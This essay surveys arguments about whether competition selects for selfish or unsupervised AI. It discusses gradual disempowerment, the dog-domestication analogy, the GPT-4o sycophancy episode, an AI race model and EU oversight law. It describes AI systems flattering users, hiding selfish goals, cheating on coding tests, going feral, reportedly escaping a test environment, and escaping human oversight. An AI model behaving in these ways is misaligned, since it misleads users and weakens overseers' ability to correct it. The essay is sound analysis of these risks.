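- Companies that automate their decisions outcompete those that don't.
- Automated companies can supply each other with nearly everything they need.
- Owners lose the ability to redirect their companies, even though the AI follows instructions.
- Companies and governments fail to agree on limits.

This argument depends on owners losing control, and Critch's story leaves that loss rather unclear. He writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce successful business practices. That sounds like AI with the wrong goals, in which case the story is not about obedient AI. An obedient AI could run a mine at top speed and still give the profits to the mine's shareholders, who could spend them on clean water.

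Competition can remove human oversight even when AI is obedient, if the owners themselves order the checks to stop. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a year while their boards review the AI's decisions every month. If only one board stops, its company acts faster and earns $12 million while the other earns $6 million. If both stop, neither has an advantage, uncaught mistakes pile up, and each earns $8 million. Each company earns more if its board stops, whatever the other board does, so both stop and end up worse off, even though the AI has obeyed every instruction. Both boards might have preferred a binding agreement to keep the reviews, but neither could get one by instructing its own AI.

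Consumers could be a safeguard because companies need people to buy their products. Selling only to other companies doesn't by itself remove that dependence. For example, a mine may sell only to machine-makers, but if the machines make bread, the mine still depends on people who buy bread. The dependence ends only if automated companies keep reinvesting their earnings and nobody takes the money out to spend.

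Competition could favour companies that never pay anything out, because they grow faster, but how much faster depends on how much the others pay out. Suppose two groups of companies both earn 10% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything and the other pays 1% of its earnings to people. After 50 years, the first group is only about 5% larger. If the second group paid out half its earnings, the first would be about ten times larger. Supporting people is therefore a serious competitive disadvantage while it takes up much of the economy's output, but a minor one if AI makes the economy vastly richer. The dangerous period would be the transition, when companies can already do without workers but supporting people is still expensive.

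Critch says developers can give every AI a strong preference against pushing people aside, but he also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and design ways for companies to cooperate. He doesn't think all competitive processes are bad, and he cites work showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, think and cooperate. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and fairly content, whatever its leaders think of them. If it were funded mainly by taxes on AI profits,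 it would have much less reason to do so.

The effects could reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to lobby against limits on AI and win over public opinion, and weaker limits would bring them more profit. Culture could also lose a safeguard against harmful beliefs. In the past, groups whose beliefs left their members unable to work or survive tended to lose out to other groups, but such beliefs would be less of a disadvantage if AI did the work.

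The argument has these premises:

- Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
- AI will do most of that work better or more cheaply.
- Voting, buying and owning are too weak to protect people once institutions no longer need them.
- Losses of influence in one area cause losses in others.
- People fail to coordinate in time to stop this.

The argument depends on the claim that voting, buying and owning are too weak to keep people in control. If they were strong enough, people could stop working and still govern, much as a retired owner can live off a company that others run. Mowshowitz defends the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) and adds a premise that he thinks its critics overlook. Owners will give AI systems a goal and let them pursue it unsupervised, because owners who insist on control will lose to those who don't. On his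 account, this doesn't require the AI to be misaligned, or to disobey, revolt or collude with other AIs.

Mowshowitz also stresses that people can currently strike, rebel or refuse to turn up. Even dictators have had to keep enough people alive to work and fight. If AI takes over both the work and the fighting, people lose that leverage, but the loss affects ordinary citizens far more than the people who own the AI or command the army.

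### Whether owners could notice and stop

The economist Tyler Cowen objected along these lines in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). He expects many people to own AI, since developers can already copy advanced models cheaply. He also points out that an individual has never had bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies rarely unite this way. AIs in China and America seem unlikely to collude either, so he considers "checks and balances forever" much more likely than disempowerment.

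Mowshowitz replies that people can lose control without anyone colluding against them. People would have to act together to keep control, and competition among AIs makes that harder. This answers Cowen's point about collusion, but it is a weaker answer to his point that if people own all the AIs, they should receive the profits from the AIs' work. Wiblin also raised the ownership point when he interviewed David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors.

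Davidson (2025) develops this objection in the most detail, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, people can quickly make more AIs, which may push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax the wages. Davidson sees no reason why competition would make people give up ownership, because an owner can let an AI make money without supervision and still keep the money. Mowshowitz's premise gives companies a reason to stop directing the AI's work, but not to let it decide who gets the proceeds.

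Most people own little capital, however. Davidson accepts that power could become extremely concentrated, with everyone else dependent on a few owners and officials. He guesses that a world where technically aligned AI leaves *all* humans without power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The difference may be little comfort to someone who lives on wages, but it changes the remedy. Wider ownership and stronger democratic rights would help against concentration but do little against machines that no owner can redirect.

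Davidson also thinks that leaders would see the danger coming because truthful AI advisers would warn them. Only a few governments and companies would have to agree, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes agreement easier. In the example of the two boards, suppose each company promises to keep its reviews for as long as the other does, and to stop for good if the other stops. A company that breaks the promise gains $2 million this year and loses $2 million in every later year. It will keep the promise if it values a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today, which most companies do. Each company must also be able to verify the other's reviews, which is much harder with hundreds of companies in several countries.

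Duvenaud is less hopeful, saying in the interview with Wiblin that ordinary competition can create a race to the bottom even if everyone's AI is perfectly aligned with its user. People have often seen a disaster coming and still failed to cooperate. It is unclear whether better advice would change this, since an adviser can show each side what it would gain from a deal but can't make the other side honest.

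Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own position. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. In this scenario, people increasingly prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and sellers supply it. Those who object start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. It also weakens his argument that consumers would protect themselves by copying people who visibly flourish, because customers here choose the product that misleads them. But the scenario relies on AI that is somewhat misaligned, though not power-seeking, so it doesn't show that firms without human oversight would win even if their AI were obedient.

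Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of key decisions. Mowshowitz doubts that this would achieve much, because overseers who can't follow the AI's reasoning, and who know that arguing will slow things down and may get them fired, will tend to approve whatever it suggests. This is a serious problem for technical decisions but less so for decisions about aims, because a shareholder doesn't need to understand how a factory works to vote for a larger dividend.

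Davidson questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since aligned AI might be wiser and less selfish than the people it replaces. He thinks refusing to rely on it could be a grave mistake. He would also leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, when people can see the problem developing and use better AI to address it. Mowshowitz doubts that people will have much time. The writer Benjamin Todd, summarising the paper, suggested that the process could take five to ten years, but Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner. He adds that some steps, such as making very powerful models available to everyone, may be irreversible.

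Resistance could change the course of events before then. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat society as nearly passive, including feedback that worsens the problem but neglecting feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and Hollywood writers more recently went on strike to demand limits on AI. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ.

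These examples make a smooth, uniform decline less plausible, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself says the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Differences between countries could help people by preserving alternatives, or they could lead strict countries to loosen their rules to keep up, as in Critch's story. Which happens would depend on how easily companies can move and how much business a strict country can afford to lose.

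### What the view predicts

If this view is correct, some of its effects should appear well before anyone loses control of an economy. The objections make different predictions:

| What to observe | If unsupervised companies win | If owners and citizens keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks | Companies drop them even for rare, costly decisions | Companies drop routine checks and keep people on costly decisions |
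| Growth | Companies without checks steadily outgrow similar companies with them | Their lead is small, or expensive failures wipe it out |
| Profits | Automated companies keep reinvesting when shareholders want the money | Shareholders can still take the money out |
| Public services | They get worse as taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages | Voters can still protect them |
| Known problems | Boards leave them alone because fixing them would help rivals | Boards fix them or agree on common rules |

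*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests watching whether designers increasingly build interfaces for AIs instead of people. This sign would be easy to misread, since barcodes are also easier for machines to read than for people, and shops still decide what to sell. A comment on the same post points out that oversight can fail because an institution responds slowly to a known fault, or avoids responding for fear of legal liability. Tests that measure only whether a supervisor spots the fault would miss these failures.

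Fewer supervisors or lower wages would fit both columns of the table. The clearest evidence for the strong form of the view would be a case where a company's owners want to change what it does and their AI would carry out the change, but they can't go ahead because competitors would drive them out of business. If that happened only to small owners while the largest could change course freely, it would support Davidson's prediction of concentrated power instead.

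## The view that people select for helpful and obedient AI

Hendrycks and the writers on disempowerment expect competition to override what people want from AI, but the philosophers Boudry and Friederich think people will do much of the selecting, based on what they want. They accept that AI systems vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates. But dogs also meet these conditions, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. So knowing that AI evolves isn't enough to tell whether it will become selfish. We also need to know who decides which systems to copy.

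### Wolves, dogs and language models

Boudry and Friederich borrow Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. How Darwinian a population is depends on several factors, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes have small effects, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce.

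AI development is a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas a wild population would change in small steps. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on foresight. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do and choose which results to keep. Choosing matters more than predicting. Mutations are as random in dogs as in wolves, yet breeders have made dogs into very different animals by choosing which puppies to breed.

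| | Wolves | Dogs | Commercial AI | Feral AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and mating | Random mutation and mating | Mostly engineering and training | Copying errors, or the AI's own redesign |
| Who decides which variants multiply | Nobody | Breeders and owners | Developers and customers | Nobody, or the AI itself |
| Traits that spread | Those that help wolves survive and breed | Those that people want in a dog | Those that developers and customers want | Those that help the AI copy itself, unless it plans otherwise |

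In this usage, AI is domesticated if people control its copying and further development, and feral if it copies itself and competes for resources such as computing time and money without human control. By this standard, AI has been domesticated so far. For example, people at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models. Biologists disagree about what counts as domestication. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) argues that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others, and that human control is too narrow a test. This disagreement matters little here, because the argument about AI depends only on who controls the copying.

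Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that AI evolves, and dogs also meet those conditions. He then predicts that AI will be selfish, but selfishness is typical of blind selection, which dogs have undergone little of since people took charge of their breeding. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't rule out Hendrycks's reply that competitive pressure dictates which traits people select for in AI.

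They also warn that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI for lethality and control every copy. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry notes that breeders selected pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression towards other animals, but not towards their guardian. Obedient AI might similarly be a danger to everyone except its owner. The invoice AI that pays weak suppliers late, for example, serves its owner at the suppliers' expense.

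An intelligent AI might work out what its developers want and fake it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI needs some selfishness before it has a reason to hide any, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Removing openly selfish systems does little by itself to spread hidden selfishness. If 100 candidate systems include 89 that are docile, ten that are openly selfish and one that hides its selfishness, discarding the ten raises the hidden one's share from 1% to about 1.1%. Repeating the test doesn't raise it further, because the docile systems pass too. Hidden selfishness spreads only if new cases keep appearing or if the trait also helps a system score better than its honest rivals, as it might if the system cheats on a coding test and conceals it.

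Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI went feral, many generations of competition for survival could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They don't think this would follow automatically from a loss of human control, because a highly intelligent AI might plan its own evolution and avoid blind selection. This counts against the Darwinian argument but does little to reassure anyone worried about losing control. Domestication is also reversible. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how animals and plants become feral, describes how many domesticated organisms have gone feral, even though domestication often leaves organisms less able to thrive in nature.

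### What made flying and nuclear power safer

Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks's point about competitive pressure with two dangerous technologies that became safer while companies and states competed over them.

Boudry and Friederich's main example is aviation. Airlines need passengers, who want to arrive safely, so an airline that neglects safety can lose its reputation or go out of business. One such airline was Pan Am, which went bankrupt after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed failures in its security. They say that costly legal settlements contributed, but the dates suggest that the loss of customers did more damage. Pan Am filed for bankruptcy in January 1991, and a jury found it guilty of wilful misconduct only in July 1992. Travellers had been avoiding the airline in the meantime, and it was also short of cash for reasons unrelated to the bombing.

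But regulators, as well as passengers, helped make flying safe. They must certify an aircraft design before it can carry passengers, and in most countries a public body investigates crashes. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes but kept its safety rules. Competition increased, and the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall. This is good evidence that safety can improve under fierce competition, but since the safety rules stayed in place, we can't tell from this case what competition would have done without them.

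A more recent case had the opposite result. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to be able to fly the new 737 MAX without simulator training, which would save money. Boeing, under pressure from Airbus, promised them this, but it left pilots unfamiliar with software that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

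Customers matter even less in nuclear power, because a household can't tell which reactor its electricity came from. Boudry and Friederich point out that nuclear energy causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting the major accidents, and that the theoretical frequency of reactor core damage has fallen over decades. Only the core-damage estimates, which come from engineering models, show a trend. The death figures compare nuclear power with other energy sources. The pressure behind the trend came mostly from governments and the industry's self-policing. American operators set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. US law caps their liability but also makes every operator contribute after a serious accident at any plant, which gives each of them a stake in the others' safety. Many of the world's reactors also belong to state companies or regulated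 monopolies, which face limited competition.

Boudry and Friederich mention that some analysts now consider nuclear safety rules excessive. If those analysts are right, regulators have demanded more safety than companies would have chosen, so the extra safety came from regulation rather than the market.

Boudry and Friederich say that competition need not erode safety, provided that consumer preferences, regulation and liability favor it. Their argument depends mostly on that condition. They don't try to calculate how much each factor contributed, and this evidence wouldn't allow it. Passengers probably made a real difference to safety in aviation, on top of strict rules, while electricity customers made almost none in nuclear power. The two histories refute the claim that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they give little support to the idea that buyers alone would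 make AI safe.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than either technology. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand well, such as a loss of coolant, and inspectors can check for each of them. Advanced AI could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate power in a few hands or seize resources itself, and regulators may not think of every danger in advance. Still, they see no reason why having many uses should favour selfishness in AI. They argue that more uses will bring more tests and rules, each of which selects for something people want. This answers Hendrycks on selfishness, but someone worried about harm in general could accept the whole argument and still be worried.

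AI is also opaque. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said of AI models at a Council on Foreign Relations *CEO Speaker Series* event that "we grow them more than we build them". Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. They admit that this sometimes went wrong, as when breeders produced poisonous potatoes. *Are AIs like animals?* cites the domesticated silver fox as a famous case of unintended results. Breeders selected the foxes for tameness, and by the usual account the animals also developed floppy ears and patchy coats.

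Floppy ears are easy to see and harmless. A poisonous potato looks like any other, but a chemist can test for the poison once somebody suspects it. Breeding without understanding therefore works fairly well when bad traits show up quickly or the breeder knows what to look for. It works much worse for behaviour that appears only in rare situations or looks like a good trait to the person choosing.

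### Pleasing the customer

Tyler Cowen made the case for human choice in 2023, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution). He could not see why Hendrycks, without a formal model, put the chance of catastrophe above 80%, and named two things any such model should include.

One argument for this view is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Users' preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 was also a form of selection. Cowen asked how much ruthlessness people want in those who work for them, and said that he doesn't look for ruthless employees himself. He acknowledged that it depends on context and wondered whether finance bots might be an exception. That exception may be large, because someone who would hate a ruthless assistant may want a negotiator who is ruthless to the other side.

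The other is that people can discipline an AI with a contract, as they do with human workers whose effort they can't observe. Suppose careful work costs a worker $10 in effort and raises the expected result by $30. If the worker pays the employer a fixed fee and keeps the rest, being careful leaves the worker $20 better off, so the worker is careful. A worker who dislikes risk will want extra compensation for taking that deal, so the employer may offer a share of the result instead. A 40% share gives the worker $12 for being careful, which is enough to cover the $10 of effort, but a 30% share gives only $9, which isn't. Cowen expects AIs that dislike risk to slack somewhat but still do a fair amount of work, and says people might stop investing in AIs that did none.

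Such a contract can influence an AI directly only if the AI cares about its pay. More realistically, the contract would bind the company that sells the AI. Either way, it covers only results that the buyer wants and can measure, so no buyer would use it to penalise the invoice AI for paying weak suppliers late.

The engineer Eric Drexler has a similar view of AI's motives but a darker view of where pleasing people may lead. His essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), later renamed *The Resource Frame*, contrasts AI development with evolution. An animal that dies leaves no further descendants, so evolution builds self-preservation into every other trait. AI developers select parameters (the numbers inside a model), designs and training methods for how well they do a task, not for whether a particular system continues to exist. An AI product may also consist of dozens of models that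 each run only briefly, with no lasting individual that could compete to survive.

Drexler accepts that AI could still have some goals of its own. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to live and gain power, and they can reproduce those patterns. He also lists economic pressure on AI and on companies among the things that could produce systems with their own drives, and adds "beware!" He argues that such drives would result from particular conditions, which people can change, rather than from intelligence itself. He proposes instead dividing large projects among AIs that draft plans, people who choose among the plans, AIs that carry out limited tasks and AIs that check the results. This would keep people making the decisions, but it would not stop a competitor from leaving them out.

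He worries most about AI that evolves towards "pleasing humans", with catastrophic results for their judgement and values. He compares it to social media, where companies tuned their feeds for engagement and got addiction and polarisation. Those feeds did what their makers selected them to do. Cowen could therefore be entirely right that people spread the AIs that please them, and this selection could still be what causes the harm.

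### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A clear example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

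A hypothetical example shows how a modest shift in weights could have such an effect. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 60% of the total and user ratings for 40%, the honest answer scores higher, by 8 points to 7.2. If the developer swaps those weights, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.8 to 7, even though neither answer's ratings have changed.

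The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch, but none of them measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like it, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which is what most trials collect. A user who hears that a risky business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up that afternoon and lose the money a year later, and a one-week trial won't connect the two. The harm can go well beyond bad advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compared what companies said about flattery with what they did, was prompted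 by an article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about people whose chatbot conversations had sent them "spiraling".

This episode partly supports Boudry and Friederich's view. People controlled the model throughout, noticed an undesirable trait and removed it within days. OpenAI also promised to block future launches over problems of this kind, even when user trials look good. But the developer corrected the model through its own judgement, helped by public complaints, and OpenAI reports no loss of customers. In the Price equation's terms, selection by users favoured flattery and redesign reversed it. The flattery was also blatant enough for people to mock. A milder version that raised users' approval by a similar amount might have survived, and a company with less to lose from public embarrassment might have kept it.

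### A race to the top

Amodei hopes that competition can also improve the developer's judgement. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach describes Anthropic's founding thesis as having two parts: safety-minded laboratories must stay among the leaders, and their competition on safety will lead rivals to raise their own standards in a "race to the top". A careful and successful company could attract customers and employees who care about safety, and show regulators that stricter standards are practical. Rivals would then have a reason to match it. Dubach thinks this second part of the thesis is now under strain.

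*Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that competition fixes some problems. Customers get upset when a model is unreliable, so companies hurry to repair it, and once one company finds a solution, the others come under pressure to follow. This applies less to flattery, which people liked in the trial, and not at all when the customer gains from harm to someone else. Whether prices can reflect traits that buyers can't see is a harder question.

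Rivals also have to see a company's restraint before they can copy it. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic had a version of Claude that it could have released in 2022, but Amodei held it back for more safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Imitation is more plausible for visible practices, such as published safety tests, that a customer or regulator can ask every company to match.

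### The dispute over how close AI is to going feral

Müller and colleagues, whose paper on evolvable AI warned of uncontrolled evolution, think the comparison with dogs is falsely reassuring. Boudry answered them in his essay about the sorcerer's apprentice, which he condensed into a letter to *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026). They replied in July 2026, and Boudry responded again in *What Does AI Want?* Both sides think blind evolution of AI would be dangerous and support a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. They disagree about how near the danger is and how much protection breeding gives.

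Müller and colleagues objected that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so thousands of users and hobbyists shape what spreads, and they think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, so their choices are less likely to converge on a single selfish type. This is a good answer where tastes differ, but it is weaker for traits that nearly every buyer wants, such as speed and low cost, because almost all breeders will select for those.

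They had also warned that companies may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement or the ability to get past filters. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, and compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. But he attributes the harm to human greed and argues that calling the product selfish adds nothing. The disagreement here is mostly about words, since the harm is the same under either description.

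Müller and colleagues warn that breeding AI for cognitive ability, unlike breeding cattle for milk, may erode control. Boudry disagrees, pointing to chess programs, which have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming rebellious. His example shows that intelligence needn't create a motive to evade control. But chess programs can only play chess, whereas an AI that can write software and persuade people has abilities that would help it evade control if it ever had a reason to.

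They also disagree about how to classify current research. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system keeps promising versions as parents for the next round. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry counts it as breeding because success depends on two sets of programming problems that people chose. He contrasts it with Tierra, an older simulation in which programs competed for memory and processing time with no goal set by a person. He is right that people still control the selection by choosing the tests, but they now leave the agents to write the changes.

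Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI leverage over people whether it evolved or arose in training. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, since they imitate human text and have nothing to gain. *Instrumental succession* offers the same explanation for models that seem to protect themselves. Boudry also argues that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on its future spread. The GPT-4o update is a difficult case for that claim. Users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up, and OpenAI used those ratings in training, which made such answers more common in the next version. Boudry can still deny that the AI had selfish goals, since it wasn't scheming to survive, but a misleading behaviour did spread because it worked on people.

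Boudry also argues that AI systems wait passively until someone gives them a task. That describes a chatbot better than an agent that works through a long job by itself. Readers of his essay said that an agent built on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. If that happened, it shows that an AI can escape while pursuing a task that people gave it. Ferality would also require copies that persist, compete and pass on their differences.

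Müller and colleagues repeat that developers can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare disasters. Boudry largely agrees, saying that the same was true of all breeding until recently and that it is "not without risk". But a flawed AI model could do much wider harm than a badly bred dog, which can hurt only the people near it, because a company can run the same model for millions of customers at once.

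Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, but he doesn't expect that to end civilisation. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Obedient AI would also help to hunt down feral AI. Parasites do sometimes wipe out their hosts, though, as a chytrid fungus has done to dozens of amphibian species. And parasites tend to spare their hosts because they need them, whereas a feral AI that could pay for its own computers might not need people.

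The last disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts fear the collapse of society. They compare the situation to the time before COVID-19, when, they say, scientists already knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach people, and stricter rules could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. He also replies that precaution causes harm of its own. His example is countries that turned away from nuclear power and burned more fossil fuel, which killed people through pollution. But he accepts that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special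 treatment.

The size of the risk matters more for some policies than for others. A ban on releasing self-copying agents gives up very little that anyone wants, so it makes sense even if the chance of disaster is small, and both sides support it. Slowing all AI development would also delay its benefits, so the case for it depends mainly on the size of the risk, which neither side can estimate well.

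## The view that law or a single developer can decide the outcome

Airlines and nuclear operators became safer under rules that governments wrote and enforced. Some people conclude from such cases that a market favours whatever is profitable under its current rules, so changing the rules changes which systems spread. A government can forbid a product, make companies pay for the harm it does, or limit how many companies compete. Advantage also depended on conditions in the RNA experiments that Lewontin described, where the resistant mutant had an advantage only when a particular chemical was present.

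Someone can accept nearly everything Hendrycks says about competitive pressure and still reject his forecast if they think governments or a dominant developer can redirect that pressure. This view doesn't require faith in markets or in the good intentions of AI developers. Hendrycks himself proposes institutions to redirect the pressure.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competitors would give up under different conditions. In its model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

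The number $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If $\mu$ is 10, dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, while skill can change the score by ten. If $\mu$ is 0.5, dropping precautions can outweigh any difference in skill.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

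Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, this has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ and losing is worth $s(1-e)$, a difference of $se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$.
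- In the races it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it $\varepsilon/n$.

The teams keep cutting safety while the gain exceeds the cost, and stop when the two are equal:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, they choose less safety when there are more rivals or more enmity, and more safety when skill plays a greater role. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

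With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the formula gives a safety level of $s = 0.5$. Half of all races end in disaster, and each team succeeds 25% of the time. With complete safety, each would succeed 50% of the time. But if one team then cut its safety to 90%, it would win 59.5% of races and succeed in about 54%, so complete safety doesn't last. When both teams are at 50% safety, neither gains by changing its level alone. Its success rate would fall to 23.8% if it cut safety to 40%, and to 24.3% if it raised safety to 60%.

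Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble more than strong ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, $\Delta$. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level more than $\Delta$ below the leader's. That isn't worth doing if the leader's safety is $\Delta/e$ or less, so the leader settles there. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

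| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $\mu = 1$, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, $\mu = 1$, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, $\mu = 2$, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, $\mu = 1$, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. With $\mu$ at 5 and $e$ at 0.5, the risk is then 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

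The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race for a single prize, in which safety can only slow a team down. A company selling invoice software, by contrast, competes for years, and its customers may pay more for a careful product. The model therefore fits a race towards one decisive invention much better than an ordinary market. But it supports the claim that selection depends on conditions, because the same teams with the same motives choose anything from complete safety to almost none as those conditions change.

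Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, and having them agree to be safer than they would be at equilibrium. A law could have the same effect as such an agreement. If it held both hostile teams to 90% safety, each would succeed 45% of the time instead of 25%.

### Making human oversight compulsory

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The rule is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

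- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Under a separate article, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

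Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop may be enough. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An AI that pays invoices would normally fall outside the high-risk class, so its owner could dismiss the clerk without breaking Article 14.

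None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

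The European Union says the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that it doesn't mean to reduce protection. The delay is weak evidence that competition wears down strict laws, because unfinished standards would be a reason to wait even without foreign rivals.

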